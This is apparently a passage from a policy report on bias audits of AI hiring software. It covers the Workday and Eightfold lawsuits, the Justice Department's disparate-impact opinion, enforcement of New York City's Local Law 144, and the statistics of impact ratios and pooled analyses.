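Lin also let a disability claim proceed. One applicant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can detect signs of illness such as medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the applicants had not asked permission to add it. For a similar reason, Lin dismissed a theory about how Workday screens its own job applicants. Lin did not rule on whether either claim was true.

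In September the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. A class includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, whereas people had to sign up to join the age collective. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the collective, which by then had more than 15,000 members. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those people, that the disputed features came from two different companies, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained doesn't contain it, and declined to give an opinion on causes.

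Workday makes one comparison that resembles an audit. The applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts would include many rejections from both groups whatever the software did. A proper comparison would need the share of older and younger applicants who advanced at each kind of employer.

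The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone because of race, sex, age or disability. Lin has found only that Workday would be its customers' agent if the allegations were true. She has not set an acceptable impact ratio, and no appeal court has ruled on the agency theory in this case. Auditors can learn from *Mobley* that a suit against a vendor can proceed, but not how a vendor could show that its tool is fair.

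### Kistler v. Eightfold

Proving unequal effect requires data about thousands of people, and the applicants in *Mobley* have struggled to get it. In January 2026, two job applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold* in a California court against the company whose audits are discussed at the start of this report. Their case avoids the data problem by relying on consumer-reporting law.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and supply it to others for decisions about credit, insurance or employment. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, show people their files and investigate their complaints. An employer must get permission before obtaining a report and give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's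 scores, which rate how well a candidate matches a job, are reports of this kind. They say they never had the chance to see or correct their scores. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data from candidates and its customers.

The central legal question is whether a company that scores applicants for an employer is supplying a report to that employer or is simply the employer's tool. The more a vendor looks like an independent judge of candidates, the easier it is to call its score a report. But a vendor that insists it is only its customers' tool comes closer to admitting that it is their agent, which creates some tension with *Mobley*.

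The applicants don't need to show that Eightfold treats any group worse, so an impact ratio of 0.99 would not rebut their claim. A tool could give men and women equal scores on average and still get one woman's employment history wrong. If the applicants win, the effect on auditors would be indirect but large, because rejected applicants would receive their scores, and lawyers or researchers could collect enough of them to look for patterns without the vendor's cooperation.

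### The Justice Department's opinion on unequal effect

The federal government has turned against disparate impact, the idea that unequal effect alone can be unlawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers neutral requirements that exclude one group more than another and are not properly related to the job. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

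In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That September the EEOC instructed its staff to close all investigations based on disparate impact. One concerned a complaint by Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, that delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. She sued the EEOC. Maatman and colleagues report that the judge dismissed her case in November because a person cannot make the agency investigate, but suggested she could sue Amazon herself.

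*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) went further. In it, the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the rest of the government on the law, told the EEOC on 9 June that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues, roughly, that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer that can be liable for unequal results alone will protect itself by adjusting its decisions until the results look acceptable. It argues that adjusting decisions by race is itself racial discrimination, and that the Constitution does not allow the government to push employers into it.

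The office therefore reads Title VII as reaching unequal effects only where they make intentional discrimination likely. It sets three conditions:

1. The employer needs only a rational business reason for a practice, and ordinary requirements such as aptitude tests count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
2. The person suing must prove that a particular practice caused the gap.
3. That person must also prove that the employer could have used an alternative that worked equally well and had less unequal effects.

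The office also objects to the guidelines' rules on validation studies, which employers use to show that a test predicts or represents job performance. It counts 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the kind of study, and considers this far more than Title VII requires.

Earlier decisions support part of the opinion. In 2015 the Supreme Court warned, in a housing case, that liability based on statistics alone could lead to quotas. But the opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs* and the 1991 law. In *Griggs* the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court said that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. The office replies that the company's conduct was suspicious anyway, which may be true but was not the Court's reason. And in 1991 Congress deliberately made the employer prove that a practice is "job related" and "consistent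 with business necessity". A presumption that tests are job-related shifts much of that burden back to the applicant. The office also relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision under a different statute, on voting rights. The Court has not extended that reasoning to employment, though it may.

Opinions from this office guide federal agencies, but they do not bind courts and cannot repeal an act of Congress. A worker who has filed a complaint with the EEOC can still get a notice of the right to sue and take the employer to court. State laws have their own rules on unequal effect, which is one reason the California claims against Workday matter. The office expressly excludes age discrimination, so its reasoning does not apply to the 15,000-member collective in *Mobley*. The race claim in the same case would be harder to win if Lin found the opinion persuasive.

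The opinion did not by itself withdraw the guidelines, because that requires a separate step by the EEOC. The office described the guidelines as "still in effect" on the day the opinion appeared. An auditor who cites them should check their current status first.

### What is left of the four-fifths rule

Auditors can still calculate impact ratios whatever happens to the guidelines, and New York's bias-audit law requires the ratio under its own rules. But the 0.8 threshold has lost most of its federal backing. A company whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants has little reason to expect the EEOC to act, though it could still face private lawsuits.

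The office writes that even neutral changes count as intentional discrimination if an employer makes them to alter the racial balance. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. On the office's broad reading, a company that adjusts its model to raise a ratio of 0.72 could reduce its existing legal risk but expose itself to a claim of intentional discrimination.

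In *Ricci*, the Court still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. It objected to cancelling results after people had relied on them. This is a good legal reason to audit a hiring tool before anyone uses it, in addition to the benefit to the first applicants.

The opinion also suggests that an audit would be more useful in court if it compared versions of the software, identified the component that causes any gap between groups, and checked whether the scores predict job performance. Suppose a vendor has two versions of a CV screener that predict job performance equally well and cost the same to run. One has an impact ratio of 0.72 and the other 0.88. If the employer knows this and keeps the first, the applicant has strong evidence under the 1991 law, even on the office's narrow reading. An audit that reports only the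 0.72 leaves the applicant to find the alternative, usually without access to the software.

### Rulings on the right to inspect a system

Several courts have ruled on disputes over people's inability to examine the systems used to assess them, mostly without deciding whether those systems were biased.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was the most tolerant of secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica analysed. Its maker kept the weighting of the factors secret. The court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they don't treat them as decisive, and noted that Loomis could check the answers about himself that were used to calculate his score. It required written warnings, including that the method is secret and that studies had raised questions about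 how the tool classifies minority offenders. The ruling gives auditors no right of access. The warning about minority offenders seems close to useless, because a sentencing judge has to allow for a possible bias without knowing its size.

A year later, a federal judge in Texas took a much stricter view of a secret scoring model. Houston's school district rated teachers by their pupils' test results, using a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS, and could dismiss those with low scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them. Correcting one teacher's score could also change the scores of others. The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, so dismissing them for low scores could be a breach of due process. The district then settled and agreed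 not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The case is a limited precedent because it ended without a final ruling on that claim. For auditors, it suggests that if a vendor keeps its model secret, a public employer may be unable to use the results against its employees. The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, so an unverifiable score can be a problem of fair procedure even without proof of discrimination.

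In February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system, violated the right to private life. SyRI linked records on benefits, taxes, housing and other matters to flag people for possible fraud. Officials had used it in poorer neighbourhoods and would not disclose the risk model or its indicators. The court based its ruling in part on the fact that nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. It saw a risk of discrimination against people on low incomes or with a migration background, and could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk. The government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. A court can therefore rule against a state body that refuses an audit even if nobody has proved that its system is biased, at least where the system intrudes this far into private life.

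Of these cases, *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020) came closest to ordering a bias audit. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to the police scanning faces in public places in Cardiff. Public bodies in England and Wales have a legal duty to consider how their work affects equality. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached this duty because they had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but they said this did not relieve the police of their duty. The court did not find that the software was biased or define unacceptable bias.

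Public bodies that buy such systems have reason to write an auditor's access into the contract, since they can't rely on the vendor to grant it later. It remains unclear how much testing would be enough. A police force could commission a weak study and claim to have done its duty, and *Bridges* gives only limited guidance on whether it had.

American due process rights protect people against the government, so a rejected applicant can't use the Houston ruling against a private employer. European data protection law does cover companies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a woman was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be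 enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The company could, for example, explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

This right belongs to the individual, and an explanation of one person's score can't reveal a gap between groups. A woman may learn that she would have passed with two more years of work experience, without learning that the same rule excludes twice as many women as men. But an auditor could use explanations from many applicants to decide which factors to test. The ruling also makes it harder for a company to claim that its system is too complicated or too secret for anyone to examine.

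### Whether a clean audit is a defence

A company with a clean audit can still be liable under federal discrimination law. The audit may help to show that a tool has no unequal effect, but only for the jobs, groups and settings the auditor examined. The company would need separate evidence to prove that the tool is relevant to the job. A tool that picks people almost at random can have an impact ratio of 1.0, meaning that it selects groups at equal rates, while a tool with a ratio of 0.7 can have good evidence that it predicts performance.

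In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones, and argued that the final result was what counted. The Supreme Court disagreed because the exam had still excluded individual people. An employer that uses AI to remove applicants at the first stage therefore can't rely on good final hiring figures. By similar reasoning, an auditor should measure the stage at which the software acts.

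California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, come closest to defining how much an audit should count. They allow courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it. The quality, scope, date and results of the testing matter, as does the employer's response to the results. The regulations neither require a test nor set a pass mark, but unlike most of the standards, they give a thorough audit more weight than a thin one.

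Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, presumed that companies had taken reasonable care if they followed its rules on risk management and impact assessment. It also let a company that found and fixed its own violation use compliance with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a defence. Under that text, a management certificate would have had legal value, even though a company can hold one while its tool is biased. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026 and have moved to replace it with a narrower law, so a company would be unwise to base its defence on the original version. In Connecticut, by contrast, employers have been unable to use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim since 1 October, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Such a rule stops an employer from blaming the software, but tests of the software may still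 be relevant.

Companies can also withhold bias-testing data in a lawsuit. In May 2026 Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in *Mobley*, ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she ruled this way because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the purpose of legal advice and the company had not submitted it to a regulator. She also held that Workday had not waived the protection by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet.

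Workday still cites its testing to reassure the public. After the June ruling, a spokesperson said that the company rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A year earlier, the applicants had asked for the group-membership data behind its bias evaluations, and Workday had answered that "no such data exists", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's order on that request, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). Both statements could be true, for instance if Workday's lawyers estimated people's race or sex by some other means, but outsiders have no way to find out.

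Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies run bias tests under their lawyers' direction to keep them confidential. This is sensible advice for clients, but it makes audits less likely to open up hiring, because a company could test privately first and commission a public audit only of the products that do well. However, a company generally can't rely on a confidential test in court while refusing to let the other side examine it.

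A published audit works differently because the opposing party can read it too. The certified CV vendor's staff, for example, recorded a ratio of 0.72 every quarter and changed nothing. In a California court, those records would show that the vendor had tested regularly, but also that it had known about the gap and had not acted on it.

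## New York City's mandatory bias audits

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City to get a yearly bias audit of certain software they use for hiring and promotion. The city was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial systems. Researchers have collected more than a hundred of the audits, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law. It is therefore the best-documented test of mandatory bias audits.

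### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city postponed it twice while working out the details. Perkins Coie's *New York City Adopts Final Rules* (2023) dates the final rules to 6 April 2023 and the start of enforcement to 5 July. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that a tool will assess them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day.

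The auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates, and the resulting impact ratios, for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and every combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must state how many people they excluded because their race or sex was unknown.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can keep using it under this law as long as it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The law also does not require audits to cover age or disability, so a New York audit of Workday's software could find perfect ratios without testing the age claim in *Mobley*.

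Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies to software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, which the department's rules define narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same CV scorer. One gives the score half the weight and splits the rest between an interview and a writing test, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't need an audit as long as the score never overrules the rest.

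### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

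The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a visible audit may not use such software, or may have decided that its software is out of scope. It may have put the audit on a hard-to-find page of its website or sent the notice by email. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping its audit private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

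The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the 5% figure may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The difficulty of finding audits probably applies more widely. The students were trained and knew what they were looking for, but often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. An ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better, which is a problem for a law that relies partly on applicants reading the audits and avoiding unfair employers.

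Employers with bad results also have a reason to hide them. One continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a much larger sum in court. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

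The researchers expected that this secrecy was partly due to fear of a federal investigation. Now that the EEOC has dropped disparate-impact cases, employers risk less by publishing a bad ratio, but they also have less reason to improve it.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. They gathered 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

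Many reports lacked basic information. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer started using the tool, although the law requires that date. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

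The auditors applied the formula inconsistently. An impact ratio calculated as the law requires can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Auditors had chosen the comparison group in different ways, for instance by ignoring small groups when they looked for the highest rate. Two of HackerRank's audited tools look for plagiarism and analyse images, and for these it was bad to be "selected". A reader who missed this would mistake a high selection rate for a good result.

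About three-quarters of the reports used records of real candidates. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records for a statistically sound audit. Some of this test data had little to do with the tool. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a standard random-number function. Such an audit will usually find similar results for men and women, because random scores don't depend on sex. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

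Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool. This gives them a larger sample, but it can hide bias in particular jobs, and it may reveal almost nothing about the employer that posts the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the video-interview company HireVue. They think the four reports probably share some underlying analysis. An applicant to JetBlue who reads its audit can't tell how much of it concerns JetBlue. Employers set their own cut-off scores, so one could reject far more women than the pooled figures suggest.

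Companies still advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". BABL AI gave Eightfold's matching model passing verdicts even though the race or sex of most of the people the model had scored was unknown. The researchers found no published BABL audit that had failed a tool in any respect. This could be because BABL is too lenient, vendors fix problems before the final report, or failed audits are never published.

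### Two figures that seem to conflict

In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had earlier reported that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, although its raw count of nine low ratios out of 386 would put the share at nearly 98%. These results can both be right because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios.

An audit that reports every category contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for the combinations. In each of these three sets, the group with the highest selection rate has a ratio of 1 by definition, which leaves 20 that could be low. If each had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. At the raw rate of nine in 386, the share would be about 38%. Real ratios aren't independent, and the two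 samples come from different periods, but the calculation shows that the figures are compatible.

Neither figure is the share of tools that are biased. Some low ratios will occur by chance, especially in small groups. If a tool selects half of all candidates regardless of race and a group has only ten members, the group's ratio will be below 0.8 about 17% of the time. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found were in the figures for race or for combinations of race and sex, where groups are smaller than in the figures for sex alone. But chance probably doesn't explain all of them. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants.

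### How much missing data can hide

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several audits, these applicants outnumbered those whose race or sex was known. The usual calculation leaves them out, although the tool scored them and the employer may have rejected them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much a ratio could change if it included people whose race or sex is unknown. They assumed that all of these people belong to the group in question, then considered the two extremes, in which the tool selected either none or all of them.

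- Lowest possible rate = selected members / (known members + unknown applicants)
- Highest possible rate = (selected members + unknown applicants) / (known members + unknown applicants)

They then divide each rate by that of the most selected group, which they hold constant.

When many applicants do not give their race, a published ratio close to 1 can be compatible with anything from a serious disadvantage to a clear advantage for a group. Suppose a tool selected 100 of the 200 applicants recorded as Black, and the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.55. The published ratio is 0.50 / 0.55, or 0.91. Now suppose another 100 applicants did not give their race and all of them are Black. If the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants is 100 / 300, or 0.33, and the ratio drops to 0.61. If it selected them all, the rate is 200 / 300, or 0.67, and the ratio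 rises to 1.21, which would make Black applicants the most selected group.

By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The method assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which is deliberately extreme because this will rarely be true. Very small groups also raise the figure, since a few missing records can make their ratios almost meaningless. The researchers therefore tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. The share of ratios that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%. They doubt this assumption holds in practice, because people who don't state their race or sex may differ from those who do.

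If Black applicants make up 20% of the known applicants in the example, the milder assumption adds only 20 people to the group, and the ratio stays between 0.83 and 0.99. The employer could also narrow the range without learning the race of the 100 unknown applicants, because it knows how many of them its tool selected.

| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
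|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| All are Black; the tool selected none or all of them | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 20 are Black; the tool selected none or all of those 20 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Any of them may be Black; the tool selected 50 of the 100 | 0.73 | 1.09 |

The law doesn't require auditors to publish the selection rate of unknown applicants. Adding it would take auditors almost no extra work, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it.

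### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but these often failed to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that in one call, the helpline told the supposed victim to take the complaint to the employer. The department had received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but such a poor complaints system would have been unlikely to reveal any.

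The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, drawn from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, where several *Auditing the Audits* researchers work. It found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Because these violations are unproven and one company may account for several, the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But the gap between one and 17 is hard to explain as a difference of opinion. The department reached its conclusions without using its workbook for such reviews or consulting the city's technology office, although both were available to it.

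*Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, saying the department could look for violations without a complaint but rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, much of the weakness came from how the city enforced the law rather than from its text.

The department blamed a lack of resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, check bias audits more closely and use technical experts more. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting Group, still expect stricter enforcement. DCI sells these audits and would gain from stricter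 enforcement. It also carried out the HireVue audits with the identical figures.

### What has changed in 2026

Soon after the Comptroller's report, the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money, staff and technical expertise. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) warns companies and advises them to make an inventory of their AI tools, including those for employment decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine has said he wants to regulate AI largely by enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 would be an obvious candidate. However, much of his early work has concerned prices and subscriptions, and the law sets no pass mark for him to enforce.

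New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires the city's technology department to study how the city's use of algorithms affects the hiring and daily work of municipal employees. It does not change the duties of private employers.

In September, Council Speaker Julie Menin, who once ran the department, presented a more ambitious package of AI bills. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that AI systems sold in the city would have to pass outside validation. One bill, Introduction 2602, would require this before anyone markets, sells or deploys a system. It would therefore cover vendors, which Local Law 144 does not, and employers could no longer avoid the check by giving a score slightly less weight.

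In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the bill does not separate risky systems from harmless ones. He also complains that several bills in the package would make companies comply with standards that don't exist yet. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear the cost, but its second complaint is fair, because a validator without a standard has the same problem as a bias auditor without a pass mark.

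### The case for a flawed first law

Wright and colleagues defend Local Law 144 despite the flaws they found in it. They argue that a first law of this kind matters mainly because it builds the capacity for later ones. Employers have to measure what their tools do, discuss the results and ask whether they need the tools at all. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the software, since human recruiters can also be biased and nobody has to audit them.

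The strongest defence of the law is the data it produced. Without it, researchers could not have collected 116 audits and shown how often missing records leave a ratio uncertain or how differently auditors apply the same formula. The Comptroller's staff could check the city's work because companies had published material to review. Researchers have also used the law's failures to develop specific recommendations. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and want the agency to keep all audits, old and new, in one public place. They also call for tests on more groups, such as disabled people, and for clear rules on when an auditor may declare that a tool has passed. Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what a tool does, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit. They also suggest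 a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

The evidence on habits is weaker. Researchers could find a 2024 report for only about half of the employers and vendors that had a 2023 one, and some of the 2024 reports reused data from the same period. Companies also seem to have learned habits that a later law would have to undo, such as arguing that their software is out of scope, keeping bad results private and treating a published audit as proof of fairness. No one can say whether hiring in New York has become less biased, because the unpublished results are missing from every comparison.

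The law has probably been a worthwhile experiment, at least for legislators elsewhere, but it has done very little for New York applicants rejected by unaudited tools since 2023. The experiment will bring benefits only if later laws correct its faults. The Council could start by using Introduction 2602 to define what a hiring system must achieve to pass an audit.

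## What a bias test detects and what it misses

Even if the Council sets a pass mark for hiring tools, the result of an audit will still depend on how the auditor applies it. Two auditors can apply the same 0.8 threshold to the same records and reach opposite verdicts if one combines jobs that the other analyzes separately. In 2026 researchers showed this with pymetrics, one of the few vendors that had let outsiders study its tools. Its figures looked fine for all jobs combined but poor in about one job in ten.

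### From decisions to a finding

A bias test starts with a list of decisions and the group each applicant belongs to. The auditor then chooses which groups to compare, which decisions to count together, what to measure, and how large a gap must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Each choice can change the verdict. For example, a tool may select women and Black applicants at acceptable rates but still select Black women at a low rate, and the auditor won't notice without counting Black women separately.

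To rule out chance, auditors of hiring tools usually use the two-proportion z-test. It compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that luck alone would typically produce:

z = (higher rate − lower rate) / √( r(1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here r is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. If the tool treated both groups alike, z would reach 1.96 or −1.96 only about 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues, who follow EEOC guidance, count a gap as adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

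Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. The combined rate is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.071, and z is 0.2 / 0.071, or 2.83, which is clearly significant. With 20 of 50 and 30 of 50, z is 2.0, which is barely significant. With 4 of 10 and 6 of 10, z is 0.89, which is not significant. The impact ratio is 0.67 in all three cases.

Adding applicants from the larger group hardly helps the test detect a difference. If the tool advances 600 of 1,000 people in group B and 4 of 10 in group A, z is still only 1.28. If it advances only 3 of the 10, half of group B's rate, z is 1.92, which is still not significant. A finding of "no significant difference" for a group of ten is therefore very weak evidence that the tool treats the groups equally.

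Relying on the 0.8 threshold alone, without a significance test, causes false alarms for small groups instead, as it probably did in some of the New York audits. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes tests that adapt to group size, with one method for large samples and another for small ones. It also describes a "no-power zone", in which there is too little data to reject the assumption that the tool is fair. Audits would be more useful if each stated the smallest gap it could have detected. In the example with ten people, the test would have detected a gap only if the tool had rejected at least eight of them.

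### What pooling hides

Now suppose the same tool screens for a second job, where the numbers happen to be reversed.

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each job shows adverse impact, but the pooled figures are perfectly balanced. If job 1 is in finance and job 2 is in a warehouse, that balance does not help the people in group A who wanted to work in finance.

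Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one job advances 80% of applicants from each group and another advances 20%. If 20 members of group A apply for the first job and 80 for the second, 32 of the 100 advance. If 80 members of group B apply for the first and 20 for the second, 68 of the 100 advance. The pooled ratio is 0.47, although each job advances both groups at the same rate.

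Pooling data across positions can reveal a gap that separate tests miss. If 20 small positions each advance 4 of 10 people in group A and 6 of 10 in group B, none comes close to significance when tested separately. Together they advance 80 of 200 and 120 of 200, and z is 4.0. Splitting the data reveals gaps that cancel out when pooled, but it can also leave groups too small for the test to detect a gap. Auditors therefore need to look at the data both ways. It is sensible to start with the single job because, as US guidelines point out, employers hire for one job at a time.

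Biases can cancel out within one job too. A model might favour women on one feature and mark them down on another, so that the selection rates match. Ferrara suggests computing how much each feature contributed to each decision, then training a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first model reaches its decisions differently for different groups. This test would catch some things that an impact ratio can't, but I expect it would also react to ordinary differences in qualifications, so a person would need to interpret a positive result.

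### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics screened all the applications. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games instead of sending pymetrics a CV. The games are meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from random profiles in its database. It then recommends applicants who score above 0.5, about 58% on average. The rest probably never reach a human, because the average position attracts about 2,400 applications.

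In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule because it is above 0.8. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since z is around 40 with this many applications. The researchers' tables also give an aggregate ratio of 0.839, apparently an average over individual positions, which passes too. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published their own pooled analysis with the same reassuring result.

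The results are worse when each position is tested separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.9% of their total. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of their applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group in those positions, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants. Results for groups combining race and gender are worse still, with 44% of applications from Black women going to positions that showed adverse impact against them.

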